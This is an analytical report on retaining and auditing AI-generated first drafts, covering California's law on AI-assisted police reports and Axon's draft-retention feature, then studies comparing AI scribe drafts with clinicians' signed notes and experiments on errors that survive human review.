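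The official cost estimate was low but incomplete. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations, in *SB 524* (2025), expected that costs might be minor for each of California's roughly 600 agencies but "possibly in excess of $150,000" statewide. That total averages $250 per agency, but the committee said costs could exceed it. The state's Department of Justice expected no cost. The Highway Patrol, which did not use AI for reports, expected only a minor cost for writing a policy. If a state commission finds that the law imposes a reimbursable duty, the state must repay local agencies.

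The committee's estimate covers adopting policies and making sure that AI tools comply. It has no separate figure for the hours that police and prosecutors may spend finding, reviewing and handing over drafts, which could easily cost more than storing them. Still, the tools themselves are expensive. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the department estimates a contract for one would be worth $500,000 to $3 million.

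PORAC also argued that a disclosure notice would stigmatise officers' work, even if they used AI only to correct grammar, and that defence lawyers could blame the AI for errors however carefully the officer had edited the report. The grammar example has little relevance to the final law, whose definition excludes grammar checkers. But PORAC is surely right that defence lawyers will use the notice to challenge reports. An officer who edited carefully can best answer that challenge with the first draft, because it can show the AI's mistakes and the officer's corrections.

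Its most sympathetic objection was that honest mistakes in documenting AI use or saving drafts might look like deliberate violations. An officer who forgot to save a draft could face discipline or an accusation of falsifying a report. This would be a serious problem if officers had to save each draft by hand. But the final law requires the agency to keep drafts, and software can do this automatically. If it does, a missing draft would usually mean that an administrator had chosen the wrong setting.

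The Assembly passed the bill by 50 votes to 17 on 8 September. By then, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed only two opponents, the sheriffs' offices of Riverside and San Bernardino counties. Neither police association was listed. The bill's narrower duties may explain why the list was so short. Both defence groups and Prosecutors Alliance Action supported the bill.

### Axon's retention feature

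Axon announced a feature for December 2025 that lets departments keep the AI's original drafts, as the new law requires. It is available only to law enforcement in the US, and it is off by default so that departments do not start storing drafts before they have updated their policies. A California department that uses Draft One without turning the feature on or saving the drafts some other way will break the law with its first report.

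When the feature is on, Axon saves the version that the officer previews before inserting it into the editing window, but not the officer's later edits. The saved text also leaves out headers, footers and planted errors, because the software adds these after the AI has written the draft. This helps auditors, because planted errors that the officer deleted would otherwise show up as differences between the saved draft and the final report.

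Staff with the right permission can search for drafts by officer or by recording and download them as plain text. New log entries record when somebody generates, downloads or deletes a draft, or changes the retention settings. Turning the feature on does not recover earlier drafts.

The download contains the AI's draft but not the signed report. In Axon's records system, staff can search for the drafts that belong to a particular report. If a department uses another company's system, an auditor has to match drafts to reports by officer and recording. This is usually easy, but it can be harder when an officer writes two reports from the same recording. The statute does not require agencies to link the draft to the report, so an agency can comply without a proper draft record.

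How long a draft survives depends on the Axon product the department uses.

| Product and setting | When the software deletes the kept draft |
|---|---|
| Axon Evidence, with drafts tied to the evidence schedule | After it has deleted every recording used for the draft |
| Axon Evidence, with drafts not tied to the schedule | Never |
| Axon Evidence, for a draft with no linked recording | Never |
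| Axon Records | When the department expunges the report, or redacts its narrative under a partial seal |
| Axon Standards | Never |

The first option can easily violate the statute. If a department deletes footage after two years and reports after ten, it will lose its drafts eight years too early. Axon warns departments not to choose this option if they must keep reports longer than evidence. A less obvious problem is a partial seal in Axon Records, which hides part of a case from view. If the department redacts the report's narrative, the software deletes the entire first draft but keeps the rest of the report. Departments that want to keep the draft have to download it before applying the seal.

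Keeping drafts forever satisfies section 13663, which sets a minimum retention period and no maximum, but it puts privacy at risk. A first draft may contain a false accusation that the officer later removed. If the department destroys the final report but keeps the draft, the accusation would remain on record without the correction.

### Officers' notes and regenerated drafts

Officers can add notes before Draft One writes a draft, and Axon does not store those notes. One could argue that a draft based partly on them is not "produced solely by artificial intelligence", since some of its content came from the officer. If a court agreed, an officer could avoid the retention rule by typing one sentence of notes.

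That reading is probably wrong. The statute also covers systems that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative, where the facts come mainly from the officer. If a draft didn't count because an officer supplied facts for it, agencies would rarely have to keep anything from these systems. The phrase more likely refers to who composed the text, in which case a draft based partly on notes still counts.

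Even so, the statute does not require anyone to keep the officer's notes. The log must identify the recordings, but it need not identify the officer's other input. A department can therefore comply with the statute and still be unable to trace a detail in the report that is missing from the recording. Axon's guide advises officers to think of the notes as "an informal memo for your eyes only", yet they may be the officer's first written account of the incident. Storing them would cost little, though it would give defence lawyers another document to ask about.

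Officers can also change the draft before accepting it, using buttons on the preview screen to shorten it, lengthen it or add details. An officer who discards a draft can also add details to improve it. Axon describes the saved text as the "initial version" that officers review before they insert it. This could mean the first text on the screen or the text the officer accepts. The statute's definition refers to the "initial document or narrative", which suggests the first text on the screen.

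Suppose the model's first version states that a driver "raised his hands". The officer uses the button for adding details and types that the driver raised his fists. The model writes a second version with that change, and the officer signs it without editing it.

An auditor needs both versions of the draft and, ideally, the note. If Axon keeps only the second version, it will match the signed report, and the auditor will think the officer changed nothing. If Axon keeps only the first, comparing it with the signed report will show the change from hands to fists, but the officer will also seem to have written everything else that differs, including any sentence the model reworded or invented on its second attempt.

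The original bill's "all drafts" rule would have required the agency to keep both AI versions, so narrowing it to the first draft matters more here than it does for an officer's ordinary edits. A vendor could solve most of the problem by saving every version the AI generates, but not the officer's successive edits, which would have been burdensome to keep.

An officer may also discard the AI's text and write the whole report alone. It is unclear whether this counts as using AI "partially" to create the report. The report may contain none of the AI's sentences, but reading them may have influenced what the officer wrote.

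### Using a draft in court

The statute requires agencies to keep first drafts but doesn't settle who may see them or whether they are admissible as evidence. Its only rule on the subject is that no AI-assisted draft, apart from the official report, counts as an officer's statement. In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations was also considering a separate bill, SB 11, which would have the body that makes rules for California's courts review how AI affects the admissibility of evidence.

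If a witness changes their account of an event, a lawyer can usually confront them with the earlier version. The statute seems to stop defence lawyers from treating the AI's draft as the officer's earlier version. This is fair because the officer did not write the draft and may have disagreed with it from the start.

Defence lawyers could probably still ask about the editing. Suppose a draft states that a driver "did not respond" when an officer asked to search the car, and the signed report states that the driver nodded. The lawyer couldn't use the draft alone to accuse the officer of changing their story, but could ask why they changed that sentence. The officer may have a good answer, since a nod makes no sound, and the video could show whether the driver nodded.

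The rule may also make some drafts harder to obtain in discovery. California prosecutors have to give the defence relevant statements by the witnesses they plan to call, and a draft that is not an officer's statement may fall outside that duty. But under the US Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, they must also disclose important evidence that favours the defendant. If the AI's draft recorded that a witness saw no weapon, and the signed report recorded that the same witness saw a gun, the draft would be hard to withhold. The prosecutor would first have to get it from the police, and would know to ask because of the disclosure notice.

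EFF wants drafts kept so that judges, defence lawyers and auditors can readily tell the officer's words from the computer's. Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, a guide for police leaders from the research organisation CNA, also expect the drafts and logs to strengthen discovery. They advise agencies to make their records policies and supervision strong enough to withstand legal scrutiny. However, section 13663 sets no penalty for losing a draft and does not require courts to exclude a report whose draft is missing. A defence lawyer could argue that the loss makes the report less trustworthy, and the judge would have to decide what consequence, if any, the loss should have.

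### San Diego's policy and Utah's disclosure law

Agencies need a policy even if they don't use AI. To meet this requirement, the San Diego Police Department issued an order, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), on 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. The order authorised no AI program for writing reports. It describes a disclosure on each page, as the introduced bill did, but the final law also allows a notice in the body of the text.

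To find out whether agencies keep first drafts, auditors could start with Axon's list of who used Draft One, find the corresponding reports, and check each for a notice, a signature and a stored first draft. Counting policies alone would reveal little about whether agencies keep the drafts.

The San Diego Police Department may soon have AI drafts to keep under California's requirement. McWhinney reports that in July 2026 the department asked for information about AI tools to help officers write reports, and specified that users must control the reports' content and structure. Aarons (2026) reports in *San Diego Police Department explores AI for report writing and training* that the chief, Scott Wahl, says AI could speed up report writing, while the police union wants the city to fund staffing first.

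Utah's earlier law requires less than California's and does not make agencies keep the first draft. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025, requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI. AI-assisted reports must include a disclaimer, and whoever writes one must certify that they have reviewed it for accuracy. The bill passed unanimously, the Standard-Examiner reported in *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*. Its sponsor, the former prosecutor Stephanie Pitcher, said she knew of several Utah agencies that used Draft One.

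Utah's law is broader in one respect. It applies to any police report or record that AI generated wholly or partly, according to AGORA's summary, *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*. It would therefore cover a report from a general chatbot, which California's definition may miss.

A disclaimer covers the whole report, so it gives a defence lawyer reason to doubt every sentence, which is close to the stigma PORAC feared. With only a disclaimer, an officer who corrected the draft carefully has no first draft to prove it.

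A 2026 Utah bill, SB 205, would require agencies to publish their AI policies. A substitute version would also require them to disclose when they don't use certain settings in their AI tools or when they let employees bypass those settings. If California adopted a similar rule that covered Axon's retention setting, defence lawyers could find out, before asking for a draft, whether a department had turned the setting on.

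## University of California, Irvine: AI drafts compared with signed clinical notes

An *AI scribe* is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Speech recognition transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into sections of a note. The clinician (a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) then edits and signs the note. UCI Health, the health system of the University of California, Irvine, began a pilot of two such tools, DAX Copilot and Abridge, in 2023. Its record system stored both the AI drafts and the signed notes, so researchers there could compare tens of thousands of first drafts with their final versions. Nobody could do this with police reports while Draft One kept no drafts.

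An early evaluation of the pilot, *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared physicians' notes from before and after they started using the tools. In the first month, 42 physicians spent about 5.5 minutes on each note, down from 6.6, and their notes grew about 7 percent longer. Guo and colleagues suspected that templates built into the tools had added some of the extra text, but without the drafts, they couldn't tell how much came from the AI and how much from the physicians. They had only the notes' lengths and the time spent on them.

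### How researchers paired the texts

The scribes can draft four sections of a note: the history of present illness (the patient's account of the problem), the physical exam, the test results, and the assessment and plan (what the clinician thinks is wrong and what to do about it). Clinicians choose which sections to insert.

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) examined vocabulary in 71,173 note sections from 34,726 encounters, most of them office visits. The notes came from 241 clinicians who used Abridge between December 2023 and April 2025. Histories made up almost half of the sections, and assessments and plans about a third. Cho and colleagues combined all the draft text that had the same note number and section label, did the same with the final text, and paired the two.

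Pairing by section keeps the AI's history from being compared with a plan that the clinician typed alone. But clinicians sometimes move text between sections. If a clinician moves a scan result from the history to the results, the history pair has a deletion and the results pair has an insertion, although the note has lost nothing.

A draft section may also have no counterpart in the signed note. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, started with 98,331 pairs from both tools and excluded the 32,034, almost a third, in which the final text was empty. Presumably most of these were drafts that clinicians chose not to insert. Anyone who studied only signed notes would not know these drafts existed.

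When the vendor, Abridge, announced its deployment at UCI Health, it stated that in recent implementations its AI alone had drafted over 92 percent of notes, "requiring minimal edits from the clinician". That may be true of the notes the company counted. But a clinician who ignores a draft section makes no edits to it, so a claim about edits needs to include the share of drafts that clinicians used.

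None of the paired studies at UCI Health checked the texts against the recordings, so they cannot show whether the draft or the signed note was right.

### Everyday words and clinical terms

Cho and colleagues examined how often clinicians editing a draft replaced an everyday expression, such as "high blood pressure", with its clinical equivalent, such as "hypertension". They built a dictionary of 71,386 links between everyday expressions and clinical equivalents, then searched the draft and signed versions of every section for the terms. They counted a replacement only if the everyday term had disappeared from the section and its clinical equivalent had newly appeared there.

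By this strict definition, clinicians made 7,576 replacements in 4,114 sections, or 5.8 percent of the total. Replacements account for only about one in a hundred of the everyday terms that clinicians removed, and most of the rest were cut. The signed notes contained 28 percent fewer everyday terms than the drafts and 29 percent fewer clinical terms, so the mix hardly changed, going from about 85 everyday terms for every 100 clinical terms to 86. Cho and colleagues conclude that clinicians mainly compress and organise the AI's text, and their counts support this much better than the idea that clinicians translate it.

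How much the clinicians shortened the drafts is less certain. In the pairs that Zhou and colleagues kept after removing the empty ones, the average section grew slightly, from 205 words in the draft to 210 in the final version. Cho and colleagues don't say whether they removed empty sections. If they didn't, unused drafts could account for a large part of the 28 percent cut. The early evaluation also left open where the extra length of AI-assisted notes came from. If signed sections are about as long as their drafts, it probably came mostly from the AI.

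Clinicians varied widely in how they edited. Cho and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the 207 clinicians with more than ten sections each by how many everyday terms they removed and how often they left the number of terms unchanged.

| Group | Clinicians | Average change in clinical terms | Sections with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 | −19 | 5.5% |
| High-intensity editors | 28 | −142 | 1.7% |
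| Minimal editors | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The high-intensity editors removed more clinical terms than the average draft contained (about 127 for a whole note). Their drafts must have been unusually long, and they must have deleted most of the content. Cho and colleagues think these clinicians probably restructured their drafts wholesale. The clinicians might also have left many drafts out of their notes and written their own text, which would produce similar numbers if the data included unused sections.

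"No change" in the last column means that the counts of dictionary terms stayed the same, so the section may still have been edited. For example, a section would count as unchanged if a clinician's only edit was an important correction to a dose, from 5 to 50 milligrams. The four minimal editors may have made such edits, although it would be surprising if they had edited much without ever changing a count.

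Specialty did not clearly explain which group a clinician belonged to. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes another pilot with similar differences between individuals, in which the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one physician to 69.3 percent for another. An average for a whole health system therefore describes few of its clinicians well. An auditor looking for clinicians who sign without reading should sample notes from each clinician, since a random sample of all notes might contain hardly any from the four minimal editors.

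In the dictionary, "medication" counted as the clinical term when it replaced "pills" but as the everyday term when "drug" replaced it, and the second replacement was more common. Abbreviating "rheumatoid arthritis" to "RA" also counted as a move into clinical language. These classifications are a reason to be wary of the exact number of replacements, but they matter little for the finding that clinicians mostly cut text, which doesn't depend on which words were clinical.

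### Did editing make the notes less certain?

Hedging is the use of words such as "likely" and "possibly" to avoid claiming too much. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared hedging in 62,811 pairs of sections.

The researchers first used software to score how similar each draft sentence was to each final sentence, with 100 meaning identical. They counted a pair scoring 97 or more as the same sentence, and a pair scoring at least 75 but below 97 as a rewritten one. They counted unmatched draft sentences as dropped and unmatched final sentences as inserted. They then ran a diff on the rewritten sentences to identify the clinician's changes.

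Clinicians rewrote 52,542 sentences, dropped 216,199 and inserted 165,939, or about three dropped and three inserted per section. They therefore changed the drafts more than the similar average lengths of drafts and signed sections suggest. Some sentences counted as dropped must have been kept in another form. If a clinician splits one long sentence into two short ones, at most one of them can match the original.

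The main comparison covers only rewritten sentences, because a deleted sentence and an inserted one may be unrelated. In 4,803 sections, clinicians replaced wording that had no hedging with wording that did. In 3,135 sections, they removed hedging without adding any. Zhou and colleagues also scored the direction of each change and found that 3,440 sections had become less certain and 2,516 more certain. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times.

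Clinicians added hedging words more often than they removed them, but this doesn't establish that they made the text more cautious. The rewritten sentences were also longer, and a longer passage in the same style would contain more hedging words. Hedging words in these sentences increased by 49 percent, from 6,990 to 10,381, while the total number of words increased by about 43 percent. There were roughly three hedging words per hundred both before and after.

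The word list makes the problem worse. It has 386 terms that signal uncertainty and only 46 that signal certainty, so almost any added text is more likely to push the score towards uncertainty. The list also includes "or" and "if", which appear in eight of the ten most common swaps. For example, "Take it with food or milk" contains "or" but expresses no doubt about a diagnosis.

On average, dermatologists' edits moved furthest towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists' and urologists' edits moved towards certainty. Edits to one vendor's drafts also moved further towards uncertainty than edits to the other's, though the two tools may have served different specialties. A hospital checking whether its scribe's drafts sound too certain would learn more from reading a sample of edited diagnoses than from the overall count.

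### Stigmatising language

Some words in medical notes blame patients, judge them or cast doubt on what they say. These words can influence the next doctor, and US patients can now read them online. Zhou and colleagues searched 66,297 pairs of draft and signed sections for 251 such terms. They found at least one in 21.4 percent of the draft sections and 24.0 percent of the signed ones.

Clinicians added at least one flagged word in 5,453 sections and removed at least one in 3,307. The sections with additions made up about a third of the 15,910 signed sections that contained flagged words. Human review is usually seen as a way to catch some of the AI's mistakes, but it also appears to have made these notes slightly worse.

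How much worse depends on whether the flagged words were stigmatising. "Control" accounted for more than a third of the flagged words in the drafts. A doctor may use it to describe a patient's behaviour, but also to record that blood pressure is under control. Similarly, "failure" may refer to heart failure.

After editing, the signed sections contained 3,239 more flagged words than the drafts, and "states" and "apparently" account for at least 60 percent of the difference. Both words can imply that the doctor doesn't believe the patient. But "the patient states that the pain began on Monday" is also a conventional way to show that the information came from the patient. If the AI draft had presented the patient's belief as fact, adding "states" would make the note more accurate.

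Other researchers have checked how often such words mislead. *Identification and analysis of context specific stigmatizing language in clinical notes* describes a review, at an academic medical centre, of 50 sample notes for each of 23 supposedly stigmatising terms. Only five were stigmatising every time: "combative", "hysterical", "narcotic", "refuse" and "substance abuse". One did not occur at all, and the other seventeen also had uses that were not stigmatising. "Resistance", for example, could describe a patient's attitude, a bacterium's response to an antibiotic, or the feel of a joint during an examination.

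This shorter list gives a better, though much smaller, estimate of what editors did at UCI Health. Clinicians there added "refused" or "refuses" 128 times and removed "refused" only 12 times. They also added "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian", doctors' jargon for a patient who gives a confused account, 11 times. But they removed "narcotic" and "narcotics" more often than they added them. This is fair evidence that some clinicians added judgmental wording to drafts that lacked it, but a count of all 251 terms greatly overstates how often this happened.

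Even these cases need context. In *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023) point out that clinicians have a duty to record some things that carry a stigma, such as a substance use disorder, and that leaving them out could be dangerous. They had annotators label more than 10,000 passages, then tested how well software reproduced the labels. For Johns Hopkins passages about whether a patient followed medical advice, guessing from the flagged word alone scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a language model that also used the surrounding words scored about 0.85.

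Word lists also miss sentences that disparage a patient without using a listed word. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* notes that stigma can lie in tone, phrasing or framing. If the same clinicians would have used even more listed words without a scribe, the AI improved the record overall, even though editing made the drafts worse.

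### Reading the edits by hand

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) read the changes clinicians made, which is slower than using a word list but can find edits the list's makers didn't think to look for. They sampled 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, used a diff to locate 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, and grouped these into 713 edited passages. Eight coders then gave each passage one or more labels for what the edit was about.

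| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Everyday or clinical wording | 7.2% |
| Certainty or hedging | 4.1% |

The coders agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. But the differences are large enough to show that most of the clinicians' edits concern tests, symptoms, drugs and diagnoses. Vocabulary and hedging, which word-list studies can count by computer in tens of thousands of sections, account for a small share of the edits.

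One draft had a patient taking "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 milligrams, a two-word edit. Other clinicians turned long paragraphs into bullet points, regrouped a plan under numbered problems, or moved a patient's social history into the proper part of the record. A diff will mark nearly every line of such a note, although the clinician may have changed no facts. A hospital that ranked notes by edit distance to find the worst drafts would put many of these reorganised notes at the top and the Keppra note near the bottom.

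Some edits have more than one possible explanation. In one case, the draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, but the signed note recorded a suspected drug reaction, after a negative blood test. The AI may have turned a possibility that the doctor mentioned into a diagnosis. Or the doctor may have settled on the new explanation only after the visit, when writing up the test, in which case the draft recorded the conversation accurately and the edit did not correct an AI error. Without the audio, Guo and colleagues cannot tell whether an edit corrected the AI or reflected a change in the clinician's thinking.

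### Why clinicians edit

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the same group (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 30 UCI Health clinicians who used Abridge, half of them in primary care and half specialists. The clinicians described their own editing habits and explained example edits from the earlier studies.

Seventeen clinicians mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. Twenty-five mentioned adding the detail their specialty needs, 25 mentioned meeting billing, legal and evidence requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional and quicker to read. These figures count people, not edits, so they don't show that clinicians spend less time correcting errors than polishing prose. But given these other reasons for editing, it isn't safe to assume that every change corrects a mistake.

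Their answers suggest sorting edits into four kinds, which need different evidence to check.

| Kind of edit | Example | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Removing a spouse's transplant from the patient's history | The recording, or the patient's earlier records |
| Addition from memory | Adding a symptom the patient said they didn't have | The recording, if anyone mentioned it aloud |
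| Style | Changing "black stool" to "melena" | A clinician who can tell whether the meaning changed |
| Legal caution | Changing "not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus" | The evidence the clinician had at the time |

Many of the corrections concerned who had said what. In the table's transplant example, which is real, the AI assigned a spouse's medical history to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss chemotherapy orders for a different patient, and the AI included the conversation in the draft. Errors like these would be easy to confirm from the recording.

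Additions from memory are harder to check. Several clinicians said they added "pertinent negatives", symptoms they had asked about and the patient had denied, because the scribe tended to leave them out. The recording would contain those questions, but not a rash that the doctor looked at without mentioning it. Some clinicians therefore describe what they see during the visit so that the scribe can include it, much as Axon advises police officers to do. Otherwise, they have to add it from memory, as they would in a note written without AI.

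Billing is one reason to look closely at additions. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that more detail in the note can justify billing for a higher level of visit. A neurosurgeon described making sure that a note recorded enough weeks of physical therapy to satisfy an insurer before an operation. Documenting completed work is legitimate, and nobody in the interviews described inventing any. But if a detail that supports payment appears only in the final version, the AI did not get it from the conversation, and an auditor could look for it in the recording or in older records.

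Style edits can also change facts. Guo and colleagues give the example of a clinician who replaced "a disintegrating disc" with "a bulging disc", and they group this edit with changes from conversational to standard wording. The new version is better medical English, but it is also a more specific claim about the patient's spine, and confirming it would take a scan.

The strongest evidence that clinicians add caution on purpose comes from the interviews. One clinician explained that they write "low suspicion for lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis turns out differently. Another complained that something they had called possible appeared in the draft as definite. Both might insert "likely" before a diagnosis, but for different reasons. The second would be correcting the draft to match what they had said in the room, while the first might be softening a conclusion that the draft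 had recorded accurately.

The interviews can't show how common each motive is. Guo and colleagues recruited mainly frequent users of one tool at one health system, so they probably missed people who had given up on it. Two of the 30 interviewees also co-wrote the paper. The clinicians were explaining their general habits or interpreting someone else's edit. To learn why the clinician who signed a particular note added "likely" to it, researchers would have to play the recording and ask them, preferably within days, while they still remembered the patient.

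## How often errors and opinions in AI drafts survive human editing

The UC Irvine researchers could see what clinicians changed but not which drafts were wrong. At UC Davis Health, physicians looked for errors in the drafts. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteers used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. According to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the 2026 paper on this pilot, 94.7 percent of the drafts were free of significant errors, and physicians left 14.9 percent of notes unedited. These figures can't be combined to estimate how many errors survived editing, because they come from separate measurements and neither shows what was in the signed notes.

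### Ratings of drafts at UC Davis Health

The health system asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days. Most rated fewer than 20 in total, typically about four hours after the visit. The rating form was short and covered four kinds of error.

| Error | What the physician looked for | Share of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | Something missing that the physician would have written without the AI | 18.0% |
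| Hallucination | Something inaccurate that nobody had discussed | 11.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | Something from the visit that didn't belong in the note or had the wrong person attached to it | 9.3% |
| Bias | Wording or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable groups | 1.1% |

Physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They gave a 4 to one draft's false statement that a patient had diabetes and to another's instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. The errors rated 5 included a false statement that a patient should continue their current dose of the diabetes drug metformin, and the omission of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

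Nineteen drafts contained at least one error rated 4 or 5, and the other 337 make up the 94.7 percent. This is a lenient standard. A false statement that a patient was on methadone was rated only 3, so it didn't count as significant, and neither did 35 other errors rated 3. Physicians had no concerns about 68 percent of the drafts.

All of these errors were in first drafts, since the form asked about "the draft note". Users found errors they considered serious in 5.3 percent of the drafts they rated. The paper reports no check of the signed versions for the same errors, so how often they carried over is unknown.

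The figure for unedited notes came from the scribe's vendor, which could supply it for only 960 notes. Physicians changed no words in 143 of them. The paper doesn't report whether any of the 19 drafts with serious errors were among those 143. If physicians left such drafts unedited as often as any others, about eight in every 1,000 notes would have had a serious error and no edits. The true number could be zero if physicians caught every serious error. The total number of errors carried into final notes could also be much higher, because errors can survive in edited notes.

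Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, treats the unedited notes as a sign that doctors stop checking when a tool is nearly always right. That may happen, but these figures are poor evidence for it. Physicians found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the drafts they rated, so a doctor who checked every line could still have left far more than 15 percent unedited.

The amount of editing didn't match the number of errors either. Physicians gave all 26 rated ear, nose and throat drafts a perfect score, yet the specialists who used them changed a median of 34.4 percent of the words. Family physicians, whose drafts included some of the worst in the pilot, changed a median of 8.3 percent. A hospital that judged its scribe by edit rates would have concluded that ear, nose and throat had the worst drafts, though the editing figure for that specialty covers only 21 notes.

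The UC Davis researchers suggest monitoring the share of unedited notes over time to detect changes in doctors' vigilance. This could work for a single doctor if the quality of the drafts stays the same. If the scribe improves, even a careful doctor will leave more notes unedited.

The physicians probably missed some errors, since they were rating drafts from their own visits and nobody compared the drafts with transcripts. Their ratings come to about 0.4 errors per draft, though the form counted at most one error of each kind. The Hospitalist reports that a 2025 study of five AI scribes found an average of 3.0 errors per case. The tools and methods differed, so the gap doesn't show how many errors the UC Davis physicians overlooked. It is still a reason not to treat 94.7 percent as a general figure for AI scribes.

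The pilot also did not include notes that physicians had written alone. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared AI notes with human ones. The AI notes scored consistently lower, especially on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The low score for thoroughness fits the UC Davis finding that omissions were the most common error.

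### What clinicians in Hawaii reported

A larger pilot relied on clinicians to report how much they had edited. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) covers 79 clinicians at Hawaii Pacific Health who generated more than 25,600 notes with Abridge between December 2024 and February 2025. The clinicians rated the quality of only 494 of these notes, under 2 percent. They reported that 83.6 percent of the rated notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the text, and that 21.1 percent needed none. They gave 86.6 percent one of the top two marks for accuracy.

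Nobody counted errors independently. A clinician who overlooks an error will rate the note as accurate, so careless checking would improve the score.

The same pilot gives a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Before it began, 25 of the 79 clinicians reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. But according to the record system's logs, after-hours work by the 45 heaviest users of the scribe fell by less than four minutes a day, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The two results cover different groups, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, Harvey and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have misjudged how much time they saved, and they could have misjudged their editing too.

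The vendor deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so nobody can now check the clinicians' accuracy ratings against them.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

Neither pilot could measure how many errors clinicians missed, because nobody had a complete list of the errors in the drafts. Experimenters can get around this by planting errors themselves.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design of an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with AI-generated replies that they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors.

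Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One reply misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed about two thirds of the four faulty replies, and only one physician corrected them all. Afterwards, 90 percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent that they were safe to use.

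Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 65 percent missed each error, so at least four of the 20 physicians must have edited each faulty reply without correcting the error. A clinic that counted edited replies as successfully reviewed would have included these dangerous messages.

The ketoacidosis error was mainly an omission, since the reply gave generic advice about stomach viruses and did not mention the emergency. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that a reviewer can check a false statement against a record but can find an omission only by redoing the work. The 20 physicians had the patient's message, but they had to make their own diagnosis from the child's symptoms to notice what the reply lacked, and only five caught the problem.

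Researchers who plant errors in drafts can count directly how many reach the signed text. In ordinary use, comparing the two versions shows which sentences stayed the same, but not which of those were wrong. Every physician also gets the same planted errors, so one physician's higher score can't be the result of easier drafts. The absurd sentences that Axon lets police departments plant are too obvious for this kind of measurement.

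All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of the 15 misses were due to automation bias. If five of 20 similar physicians had missed the ketoacidosis without a draft, the draft would probably account for about ten of the misses. If 14 had missed it, the draft would account for about one.

### Experiments with a comparison group

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 with cancers that AI had missed. On these 14, radiologists working without AI had 32 percent higher sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) than those working with it. The cancers were the same in both cases, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

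Eye-tracking can also pick up differences in how radiologists check that a comparison of drafts and final reports could not reveal. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on points in the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. The small difference suggests that the AI's miss made them search a little less thoroughly.

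Another experiment separated two ways AI can influence a reader. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, an AI rated how suspicious scans looked, and the researchers secretly changed 30 percent of its ratings by one category. They measured automation bias by showing radiologists the AI's advice before they made a decision, and anchoring by showing it afterwards and recording whether they abandoned a correct answer. A stored first draft can't be used to separate these effects because it doesn't include the editor's own initial answer.

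Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 percent did. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free advice. This gap combines the harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

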